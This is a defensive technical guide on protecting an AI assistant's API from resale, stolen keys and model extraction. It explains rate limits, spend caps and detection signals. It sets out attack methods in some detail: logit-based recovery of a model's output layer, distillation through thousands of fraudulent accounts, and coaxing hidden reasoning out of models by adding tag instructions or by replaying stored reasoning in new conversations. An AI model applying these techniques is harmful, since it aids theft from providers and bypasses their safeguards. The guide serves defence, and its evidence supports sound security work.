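Other attackers are less careful. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a wave of automated sign-ups for a free trial at an AI video company. In one month, the login company Okta recorded over 105,000 attempts from only 251 addresses, or about 418 per address. A limit of five sign-ups per address per day would have stopped at least 64% of the attempts.

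That calculation depends on the dates. A technical report by Okta gives the period as June 2023 to July 2026. Over that period, each address would have made one attempt every two or three days and would rarely have reached any limit. The year 2023 is probably a misprint, because Kirk, who works at Okta, describes a single month "this year".

### When attackers have many accounts

An account limit fails the same way an address limit does if accounts are free. Suppose the retailer allows each account 40 questions a day. A reseller with 1,500 accounts can take 60,000 answers a day and double the retailer's bill without any account exceeding its limit. Code to rotate accounts is common in the projects Hou and colleagues studied.

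Poison Claude, a service Okta investigated, sells access in this way. It says it gathers accounts with free cloud credits, sends each customer's request to one of them, and charges 5 to 15% of the official price. An exposed status page listed 872 active users.

Stripe, the payments company, has published the most-quoted figures on how common such accounts are. *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (Bakouch) links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network to multi-account abuse. *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking* (Roberts, 2026) applies the same fraction to "token thieves", but Bakouch's definition is broader and includes people who reuse promotional coupons. Stripe also gave a figure of about 7% in an interview transcribed by Every. Stripe sells a tool for blocking these accounts and decides which ones to count,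 so the true share at any one company could be well outside that range.

Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies over two months. Stripe estimated that this saved $4.4 million, or about $8 a trial. By comparison, if the retailer limits new accounts to ten questions a day, each account can take at most 35 cents' worth of answers in its first week. A reseller charging 60% of the official price, the top rate in the marketplace that Cohen and Fogel studied, would earn at most 21 cents from those answers. The reseller loses money if creating an account costs more than 21 cents and the retailer closes it within a week.

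The retailer can make each account more expensive to open by asking for a confirmed phone number or a past order. Okta recommends passkeys, cryptographic keys that replace passwords, and reports that it hasn't seen one in any sign-up fraud it tracks. This is weak evidence that passkeys stop fraud, because Okta sells login software and attackers have little reason to automate passkeys while most sites still accept a password.

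Counting by device can link accounts that look unrelated, and Stripe's tool combines device details with addresses and email domains. But Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, examined a free program that creates Amazon accounts in bulk without a browser by forging the browser characteristics that Amazon's bot checks expect. The program randomises these characteristics, and Dekker argues that the randomness can help defenders spot it.

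Some companies stop offering free access. Vo, the solo founder of an AI product for product managers, ended free trials after losing tens of thousands of dollars in a year to people who farmed trials and resold the service (*How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, 2026). The retailer could restrict free access without ending it by letting only customers who have placed an order type their own questions.

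### Limits for the retailer

The retailer should set its limits from measured traffic. Suppose its logs show 120 questions in the busiest normal minute, and fewer than 20 questions a day from 99.9% of shoppers. It can then set each limit at two to three times normal use.

| What the proxy counts | Limit | Most it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| One account, minute by minute | 10 questions at once, then 6 a minute | 5 cents, then 3 cents a minute |
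| One account, per day | 40 questions | 20 cents a day |
| One account in its first week | 10 questions a day | 5 cents a day |
| New accounts from one address | 5 a day, then a phone check | 25 cents a day for those five accounts |
| Questions from one address | 60 a minute | 30 cents a minute |
| All questions, per minute | 300 | $1.50 a minute |
| All questions, per day | 120,000 | $600 a day |

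The per-address limit is loose because many users can share an address, so it would only stop a carelessly written script. The account limits are the main defense against resale. The last two limits don't depend on identifying anyone, so they hold even if an attacker has unlimited accounts and addresses.

The limits have to work automatically. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, told Fortune that thieves use up free allowances within minutes, before a fraud team can review the account. Under the retailer's rate limits, a script could use up an established account's 40 questions in five minutes.

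A shopper who reaches a limit should see when they can ask again and should still be able to use the menu of ready-written answers. Staff should review how many genuine shoppers reach each limit, especially before a sale or a postal strike. A limit based on an ordinary week in October may be too low in December.

### What a hard cap does to shoppers

A daily cap limits the retailer's loss, but an attacker can use it to shut the assistant down. An attacker who starts at midnight and sends the maximum of 300 questions a minute reaches the $600 cap at 6:40 a.m., and shoppers then have no assistant until the next midnight.

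The limit per minute has a similar effect. In an attack the size of Vercel's, the retailer's proxy would receive 1,300 automated questions a minute and about 42 from shoppers, but could admit only 300 in total. If it chose them at random, it would reject nearly four in five of the shoppers' questions.

Without a cap, the same attack could cost about $9,400 in a day. A company that makes its money from the AI feature might prefer to pay at that rate for a few hours while its staff respond. The retailer can answer most delivery questions without a model, so it should accept the interruption a cap causes.

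It can also limit the interruption by reserving capacity for established customers. Suppose it sets aside $450 of the $600 daily budget, and 225 of the 300 requests allowed each minute, for customers who have received an order. An attacker with newly created accounts can then spend at most $150 a day and can't crowd out established customers. If ordinary traffic uses $300 of the reserved budget, an attacker would need 750 stolen customer accounts, all at their daily limit, to use up the remaining $150.

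The $12,000 monthly limit on the retailer's provider key still applies. An attack that reached the $600 daily cap every day from the start of a month would use up that limit in 20 days. The provider would then refuse every request until the next month. The retailer should therefore have an alert at $400 a day and someone responsible for acting on it.

### Which provider limits stop traffic

Some spending limits only send a warning, while others stop traffic. OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* both distinguish the two, and Google's *Billing* covers the caps available directly to Gemini API users.

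| Control | At the limit | Delay and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notice | Traffic continues |
| OpenAI hard limit | Refuses requests | Not instantaneous; spending can go slightly over |
| Anthropic spend limit | Refuses requests | Customers can't set one on the default workspace |
| Google project cap for Gemini | Pauses the project | Billing data can be about ten minutes late; batch and agent jobs can overrun |
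| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Sends notices | Traffic continues |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Pauses one service in one project | Requests already running finish; overruns are chargeable |

Delays in tracking spending matter more when a thief has the key than when they only have access to the proxy. The developer on Reddit who reported $82,000 of charges in 48 hours was losing about $285 every ten minutes. Google's enforced cap would have let through roughly that much beyond the limit, because it generally uses a quick estimate at list prices. Google Cloud's reports of actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear, and someone relying on them could have lost $41,000 before seeing the problem.

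Customers have reported larger overruns. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a thread on Google's forum, one developer says spending reached €1,006.55 in May 2026 against a €600 limit. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, an OpenAI customer describes a project that spent $1,800 against a $1,000 cap, and another replies that OpenAI had removed working hard limits about a year before. The cause is unclear in both threads, but these reports are good reasons to test a cap with a small amount before relying on it, and to keep a separate daily cap at the proxy.

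Providers' default limits are too high to protect the retailer. To spend $9,000 a month with Anthropic, the retailer would need the Scale tier, which has a monthly cap of $200,000. That tier also allows 13,000 requests a minute to a small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5, about 300 times the assistant's average. Anthropic lets customers set lower limits for each workspace, so the retailer should move the assistant from the default workspace to another one and set a lower spending cap and rate limit there.

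Some caps cover more than one application. When a prepaid Gemini balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops at once, so a thief with a forgotten test key could shut down the assistant. Automatic top-ups prevent this but let the thief keep spending, unless the retailer sets Google's monthly limit on top-ups. The low spending limit on the retailer's testing project reduces this risk, and the retailer could also give the assistant its own billing account.

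Lifting a cap during an attack is risky too. If staff manually lift a Google Cloud cap, it doesn't apply again that month unless they raise the amount. Service can take up to an hour to recover, so the assistant can stay offline even after staff have dealt with the attack.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers with privileged developer accounts can remove billing limits and turn off alerts. It has handled cases where stolen credentials led to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone noticed. The proxy's credential should therefore have no permission to change billing settings, and few staff accounts should have that permission.

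### Faults that leave calls uncounted

A correct limit does nothing for requests that the proxy doesn't count. Five faults are common enough to check for.

**Only the app enforces the limit.** If the app disables the question box after 40 questions but the proxy doesn't keep count, a script can keep sending questions to the proxy. The retailer can test this by sending the 41st question directly to the proxy.

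**Regions keep separate counts.** Suppose the retailer runs the proxy in three regions and each keeps its own bucket for every account. A caller who uses all three gets 30 questions at once and 18 a minute. A shared counter fixes this but adds a short network delay to each question. Each region could instead enforce a third of the limit, but that is unfair to shoppers who only reach one. Providers can have the same gap. Bedrock has two endpoints for running models and counts requests to each separately, even for the same model, according to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock*.

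**The proxy doesn't count retries.** If the provider is slow, the proxy may time out and resend the question, up to three times. The provider may charge for every answer, while the proxy counts only one question. It should count every attempt. It also needs to distinguish a spending cap from a brief rate limit, because Anthropic uses the same error code for its tier cap as for a brief limit. Retrying can work after a brief limit but fails after the cap until access resumes.

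**Interrupted streams can go unrecorded.** Many proxies record usage only when the provider sends a total at the end of an answer. A script can read most of the answer and disconnect before the total arrives, so the proxy records nothing. A proxy that reserves tokens in advance keeps the full 1,800 reserved until it has a final figure. It should also cancel the request to the provider when the caller disconnects.

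If the shared counter is unavailable, each proxy server can allow a small fixed number of questions a minute, counted in its own memory, until the counter returns. This is a reasonable compromise between refusing all questions and answering them without a limit.

### Limiting callers without identifying them

Account limits require the proxy to know who asked each question. For an assistant that answers questions about health or debt, the resulting log would be sensitive. Anonymous rate-limited credentials let a server enforce a limit without learning which user is calling.

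ARC is a design proposed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. A shopper would sign in once, and the login service would issue a credential containing a secret known only to the app. For each question, the app combines the secret with the date and a number from 1 to 40 to produce a tag. It also sends a cryptographic proof that the credential is genuine and the number is in range. The proxy can't link two tags to the same shopper. But if the app uses the same number twice in a day, it produces the same tag and the proxy refuses the second question, so the app can ask at most 40 questions a day.

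The design doesn't help against pooled accounts, because 1,500 accounts would still get 40 questions each. It also makes them harder to find, since the proxy can no longer detect which accounts behave alike, and it prevents the proxy from suspending an account in the middle of the day. A reseller could also share a credential among its customers, though only up to the credential's limit. The retailer would have to rely more on checks at sign-up.

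Each tag also allows one question of any length, so the proxy would need strict size limits to control the cost. Shoppers who ask the retailer about a parcel have to give an order number, which identifies them anyway. Anonymous credentials would suit general questions, such as how long customers have to return a coat.

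## Setting limits against model extraction

Someone who wants to copy a model needs to collect a certain number of answers only once, whereas a reseller needs cheap calls every day. A rate limit stops the copying only if it makes collecting those answers too slow.

Model extraction aims either to recover a model's parameters, the numbers set by training that determine its output, or to copy its behaviour through distillation. Distillation trains a second model, the student, on the answers of the first, the teacher. It is also an ordinary way for AI companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

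### Recovering parameters from scores

Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that a paying customer could recover one layer of a commercial model. Before a language model writes each word, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer then turns the hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

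```
scores = W × hidden state
```

W is a fixed table of parameters, with one row for each word and one column for each number in the hidden state. A vocabulary might have 50,000 words and the hidden state only 1,024 numbers, so the scores can't vary independently. Suppose a tiny model has a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, and four words:

```
parcel = a      return = b      refund = a + b      coat = 2a + b
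```

Someone who sees only the scores will find that the score for "refund" always equals the scores for "parcel" and "return" added together. Two numbers determine all four scores for any prompt, so the hidden state must have a width of two. For a real model, the researchers collected more lists of scores than the width they expected, then used singular value decomposition to count the independent patterns. The same calculation recovers W, apart from an unknown linear mixing of its columns.

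OpenAI's interface returned scores for only the few most likely words, but it also let callers raise or lower any word's score. By combining these features, the researchers could read every word's score, a few words at a time. They recovered W for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its W would cost under $2,000, but they did not recover the rest of any of these models.

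A rate limit would have been a poor defence. If each request reveals four new scores, reading 1,024 full lists of 50,000 scores takes about 13 million requests. At 13,000 requests a minute, the rate Anthropic's Scale tier allows for a small model, one customer could send them in 17 hours. A limit low enough to prevent this would also block ordinary business customers.

OpenAI and Google instead changed their interfaces so that callers could no longer combine the two features in this way. Removing only the scores would not have prevented extraction, because the researchers also had a slower method that needed only the ability to adjust them. The retailer's proxy returns only the answer's text and rejects unexpected settings, so it already blocks both methods.

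### How many answers a student needs

Distillation trains a student model on the endpoint's answers, which the retailer can't remove. The number of answers needed depends on what the student should learn and what it can already do.

Training a model in a narrow skill can take very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15. However, they had selected those 1,000 questions from 59,000 for which they had collected Gemini's reasoning, so a query limit would have had to prevent the larger collection. The open model was also already capable before this training.

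Copying a broader range of a model's abilities takes more examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in 2025 to train smaller models to reason like its own R1. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) says it found large gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the campaigns against it had collected, but it gives no minimum.

The number of queries can also far exceed the number of training examples. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly benign and uses a model to process and refine existing data, which takes many model tokens to produce a few good ones. Anthropic's account of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, fits this description. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days to the company, most of which cleaned up material it had already collected.

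### The query budget

If someone needs N answers and has k accounts that can each ask q questions a day, they collect kq answers a day:

```
days needed = N ÷ (k × q)
```

With the retailer's limit of 40 questions a day for an established account, the times are:

| Accounts | 1,000 answers | 60,000 answers | 800,000 answers | 16 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 days | 4 years | 55 years | 1,100 years |
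| 100 | Under a day | 15 days | 200 days | 11 years |
| 1,000 | Under a day | 2 days | 20 days | 400 days |
| 24,000 | Under a day | Under a day | Under a day | 17 days |

A per-account limit works well against someone with one account who wants a broad copy of the model, but fails against someone with a thousand accounts. It can't stop anyone from collecting 1,000 answers, because a single shopper's account is enough for that.

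A cap on the whole endpoint works no matter how many accounts there are. Under the retailer's daily cap, new accounts share at most $150, or 30,000 answers, a day. Collecting 800,000 answers would take at least 27 days, and 16 million would take almost a year and a half. An attacker who used the full $150 on top of normal traffic would also set off the retailer's $400 alert on the first day. A provider with millions of customers can't cap its total traffic this tightly.

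The retailer's answers are also poor training material for a general model. They are at most 300 model tokens long and are mostly about parcels, and each one takes up a place in a limited queue. An open relay to a leading model would be much more useful to someone distilling a model.

### The campaigns that providers have reported

Providers have disclosed much larger campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages about 667 exchanges per account, which an account could reach in 17 days at the retailer's limit.

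The average covers campaigns of very different sizes. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Moonshot sent over 3.4 million through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so the figures don't give a daily rate.

Later disclosures do. In June, Anthropic told American senators about a campaign it linked to Alibaba, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). Anthropic's September report covers that company and six others. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, describes a campaign against OpenAI in July. Dividing the published totals gives these averages:

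| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Nearly 29 million | About 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu's cleaning of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |

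The first four averages are below the retailer's limit of 40. The true rates were probably higher, because attackers replace accounts that providers ban, so not all the accounts were in use at once. For example, if 3,500 of Alibaba's 25,000 accounts were active at any time, each active account made about 184 requests a day.

Even 860 requests a day doesn't prove abuse on a developer platform, where one customer's agent can make thousands. Anthropic couldn't impose a limit of 40 a day without losing much of its business. A limit on model tokens would affect long coding tasks more, but a distiller could again spread the work over more accounts.

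In February 2026, Google reported a smaller campaign, in which more than 100,000 prompts tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. At 40 questions a day each, 1,000 accounts could send about that many in three days.

Some distillers avoid query limits by using answers to other people's requests, which look ordinary because ordinary people wrote them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, which got them from applications and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude, showed those customers Claude's replies and kept some of the replies for training.

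### Withholding the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers usually show only a summary, because the full reasoning is better training material. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two copies of one student model learned from a teacher in the same class as GPT-6 Astra. The copy trained on the teacher's full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than the copy trained on summaries and final answers. Someone who gets only summaries can still train a student model, but it learns less from each query.

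Hiding reasoning is harder than hiding scores because a caller can ask a model to write out its reasoning in the answer, while the model can't output its exact scores on request. Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude put its reasoning between tags before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request.

Another method exploited the way providers store reasoning between messages. The provider gives the customer's software either an encrypted copy of the reasoning or a reference to a stored copy, which the software sends back so that the model can continue its work. Attackers saved this material, opened a new conversation and got the model to turn it back into plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says they did this without breaking the encryption.

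This resembles the fault that let the staff tool's token work at the assistant's endpoint, since the server accepted something outside its intended context. Johnson reports that OpenAI has fixed the bug that allowed the transfer between conversations. Anthropic has introduced "preserved thinking", which prevents new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the stored reasoning.

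The companies report large improvements since then. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes defences that combine model training, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's own tests, which used six AI models as attackers, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

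Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction.

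These results are the best evidence for any defence against distillation, but each company measured its own defences, and Anthropic can only count extraction that it detects. A low success rate also matters less if attackers can search for methods that work. Anthropic describes one lab that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then used the few successful techniques on a large scale. If 0.2% of 12,000 techniques worked, the lab would have 24 to choose from.

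Attackers can also move to an easier target, so a provider has to protect its older models too. Zhipu, for example, gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

### Linking accounts and checking identities

If each account stays within its limit, the provider has to look for patterns across accounts. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also gave an example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

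Attackers try to hide these patterns. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Banning accounts doesn't always stop a campaign. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a network and ban all its accounts together. 新智元 reports that OpenAI does the same and sometimes bans tens of thousands of accounts in a week.

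The timing of the July campaign is more informative than the number of bans, which doesn't measure how much extraction they prevent. OpenAI noticed the campaign on 1 July and fully disrupted it on 28 July, when it involved 15,000 suspicious users. In four weeks, 1,000 accounts could collect over a million answers at 40 a day each.

Identity checks reduce k, the number of accounts an attacker can get. Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which attackers often used to create accounts. It hasn't published figures for the effect of these checks alone. The checks are unlikely to stop people who buy transcripts or use someone else's verified account.

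The retailer can already treat a past order as a reasonable identity check. Its staff can compare new accounts to find shared payment details and lists of questions that no shopper would ask, such as the same delivery problem phrased in 500 slightly different ways.

### Altered answers, puzzles and watermarks

Some defences try to make each answer less useful or more expensive rather than limit the number of answers. A provider can deliberately give suspected distillers worse answers. Anthropic did this without telling users when it released Claude Fable 5. Researchers and competitors objected that hidden changes could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said it would send suspected distillation requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell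 the user.

The objection is strong because a customer who gets a poor answer without warning can't appeal or go elsewhere. The retailer has even less reason to try this. If its detector is wrong, a real shopper might miss the deadline for returning a coat.

Proof-of-work makes the caller's computer solve a puzzle before each request. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic et al., 2022) proposes making the puzzle harder as a caller's queries reveal more about the model. In its tests, attackers had to do up to 100 times as much computing, while ordinary users at most doubled theirs. But those tests used image classifiers, and an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts may keep getting easy puzzles. If the puzzle's difficulty is fixed and each one takes one second on a processor that rents for 5 cents an hour, solving the puzzles for 800,000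 answers costs only $11, and ordinary users wait an extra second for each request.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. It can provide evidence of copying, though it doesn't prevent it, because a model trained on watermarked answers may pick up the pattern. Sander and colleagues demonstrated this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). Pan and colleagues found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) that paraphrasing the answers before training can remove the pattern. Companies that already clean their training data with another model might remove it unintentionally.

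### Theft or ordinary competition

Fortune (2026) describes the argument over Anthropic's February disclosure as one about where standard industry practice becomes theft. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate but objects to covert, unauthorised copying on an industrial scale. It says the campaigns it disclosed used false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. It also argues that copied models gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

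People who see these campaigns as ordinary competition can reply that customers pay for a model's answers and commonly use them to build other products. AI companies have themselves trained on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Interconnects also questions how much of a lab's progress distillation explains. It says that copying can help a lab catch up quickly where it lacks its own training methods, but that the benefits vary greatly between skills.

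In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategies. The US agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. But many of the exchanges Anthropic counted were for cleaning data, grading answers or serving customers, so its totals overstate how much training material the companies copied.

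Outsiders also can't easily check who was responsible. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence, as Johnson points out. Anthropic says it relied on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

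The case against stolen cards and false identities holds whether or not distillation is theft. Whether a competitor that pays with its own card may train on the answers is less clear, and depends mostly on the contract. The retailer should therefore state in its terms whether customers may collect answers for training. It should also check its own provider's terms before it trains a model on the assistant's replies.

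### Official guidance on access rates

The British government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, recommends that developers who offer an API to outside customers guard against attacks made through it, for example by limiting the rate of model access to make reverse engineering harder. It also recommends checking that a model's outputs don't let users work out non-public parts of the model, which Carlini and colleagues' results show is just as important.

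ETSI, a European standards body, turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. None of the three documents sets a maximum number of requests per minute or per day. An auditor can therefore ask the retailer whether it limits access, but can't use these documents to decide whether 40 questions a day is low enough.

The NSA, CISA and FBI put more emphasis on detection. Their advisory lists three immediate actions: detecting suspicious prompts, accounts and networks; subtly altering answers to suspected distillers; and sharing intelligence with other companies. The warning signs include heavy use relative to the price of a subscription and new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Moonshot's accounts averaged six requests a day, so they might show neither sign. Altering answers is close to what Anthropic had apologised for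 three months earlier, although the agencies leave open whether to tell the user.

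## Testing the restrictions, spotting misuse and cutting it off

The official documents set no figures, but the retailer can still check that its restrictions work as written. It should test them on a private staging copy of the assistant, with the same settings and number of servers as the live one but its own provider key.

### Eight tests

The tester first signs in as a shopper and asks about a parcel. The server should answer. If it doesn't, refusals in the other tests don't show that the restrictions work, because a broken server would also refuse those requests.

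| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 1. Send the question with no credential. | Code 401 |
| 2. Send it with a login token that expired ten minutes ago. | Code 401 |
| 3. Send it twice with the same single-use App Check token. | An answer, then a refusal |
| 4. Send it with a token issued for the order-lookup tool. | Code 401 |
| 5. Add a field that names a larger model. | Code 400, for an invalid request |
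| 6. Connect to the proxy from the report job's machine. | No connection |
| 7. With the limit for the whole endpoint lowered to 20 questions a minute, send ten at once from each of six established accounts. | 20 answers and 40 refusals with code 429, for too many requests |
| 8. Revoke the proxy's provider key, then try the key directly and ask the assistant a question. | The provider refuses the key, and the assistant reports an error |

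The third test uses an App Check token because a login token is meant to work more than once. The tester should repeat the test with a fresh token, sending two copies at the same time. A proxy that marks a token as used only after answering will accept both.

After each refusal, the tester should also look at the provider's usage figures. A proxy that calls the model first and checks the request afterwards returns the right error code, but the retailer still pays for the answer.

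Suppose the retailer passes six tests and fails the last two. In the seventh, the assistant answers 40 questions instead of 20. No account exceeds its own limit of ten questions at once, so the fault is in the shared limit. The staging copy runs two proxy servers, and each allows 20 questions because it keeps its own count. On the live endpoint, the same fault would turn the limit of 300 a minute into 600. If the assistant had answered all 60 questions, the more likely fault would have been that no shared limit was running.

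In the eighth test, the provider refuses the revoked key, but the assistant keeps answering, so the proxy must hold another working credential. The team finds a second key in the proxy's settings. A developer had added it months earlier as a backup, and nobody had listed it. If a thief had copied those settings, the team would have revoked the first key, confirmed that it no longer worked, and left the thief with the second.

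The retailer should repeat the tests after every release. The first six are also safe to run on the live endpoint, where the settings may differ from those on the staging copy.

### What theft looked like in 2026

Someone may already have a copy of the key even if the tests pass. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on incidents that Google's investigators and its incident-response business, Mandiant, handled that year. Charges in these incidents passed $100,000 in a day. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that one attacker made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. In several incidents the victim had never activated the AI services that the attacker used, so a company can get such a bill even if it has no AI feature.

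The people who steal access and the people who sell it are often different. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, distinguishes the criminals who break in from "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and resell it. One of these services, Jet Night, offered supposedly unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Google estimates that use through Jet Night left one victim with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов. Хакеры продавали безлимитный ИИ по $60*. A reseller that paid for this usage itself would need about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the bill.

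Unit 42 calls these resale services transfer stations. In some of its cases, attackers connected an exposed credential to one within minutes of stealing it. A transfer station can send tens of millions of calls a day, so many strangers can be using a leaked key within hours.

Other thieves use the keys themselves. Moses reported on Amazon's security blog in November that decoy servers had captured requests from attackers' AI agents between 3 October and 5 November. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool for security testing, and their requests included notes on the campaigns they were running. The attackers powered these agents with stolen keys for AI models (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Pirater pour survivre*). The agents graded each key by whether it worked and what it could reach, and gave a low value to keys that had been public for more than 30 days (Heaton, 2026, *Someone will pay $60 a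 month for your AI key*).

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool sold on a criminal forum. Buyers paste in stolen keys, set a budget and supply a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the attacks on other companies. The budget setting should worry defenders, because a thief who spends slowly may never set off a spending alert.

### Signals worth logging

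An unauthorized call can use a valid key and a permitted model to ask an ordinary question, so a provider that judged calls one at a time would have no reason to refuse it. The retailer has a better chance of spotting misuse because its assistant's own traffic is so uniform. One program calls one model in one region, always with the same standing instructions.

Thieves usually test a key before they use or sell it. O RLY CYBER (2026) summarises research by the monitoring company Datadog on how they test Amazon credentials. The thieves' tools confirm that the key works, list the available models across several regions, and send a tiny prompt with the answer capped at four model tokens. Antipov reports caps of one token in Google's cases. A test like this costs almost nothing, so no spending alert will catch it.

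The proxy never needs to list models because the model's name is in its settings, so a single listing request made with the assistant's key justifies an alarm. Elastic's ready-made rule for a similar pattern, *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, raises an alert when the same long-term Amazon key lists models and then runs one within 15 minutes. Elastic acknowledges that developers trying out models also set it off. The rule misses a thief who already knows which model to call, and because it runs every ten minutes, it can report a short burst only after it is over.

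Attackers also spread out their activity. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who used 19 identities in one Amazon account and changed network address with each request. After checking that the account wasn't logging its model calls, the intruder ran nine different models. In one of Google's cases, the attacker evaded rate limits by constantly creating and deleting service accounts, while watching the billing page to track the victim's charges. A count kept for each key or address would miss much of this, so the retailer should also add up use for the whole project.

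| Signal | Why it suggests misuse | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A key lists models or requests one-word answers | Thieves test keys this way | A developer or a status check |
| Calls to a new model or region | Thieves want leading models and spare capacity | A planned upgrade |
| New keys or service accounts, newly enabled AI services, or disabled logging | Intruders extend their access and hide it | A new project |
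| Prompts without the retailer's instructions, or far longer than usual | The key is serving another application | A new version of the instructions |
| One account active at every hour of the day | A script or a group of customers is using it | A household that shares an account |
| One account with many simultaneous conversations in several languages | Someone is reselling access | A business customer with many staff |
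| More requests in the provider's count than in the proxy's | Someone is calling the provider directly | Retries that the proxy didn't count |

The last signal is the most useful against a stolen provider key, because the thief's calls never reach the proxy. Suppose the proxy sent 2,500 requests in an hour and the provider counted 65,000. The other 62,500 calls came from somewhere else, and no other program should have the key. That is the average hourly rate in Google's case of 500,000 calls. The comparison needs only two totals, so nobody has to read shoppers' questions. To check prompts, the proxy can log their length and the version of the instructions without storing the text.

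The retailer can also plant a decoy key that no real program uses, for instance in an old settings file. Any attempt to use the key means someone has been reading files they shouldn't, so a decoy produces almost no false alarms, though it helps only if a thief finds it. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, put decoy Amazon credentials on a small network of fake machines. Over six days, a thief took 53 of them and tried to run Amazon's cheapest generative model within ten seconds of each theft.

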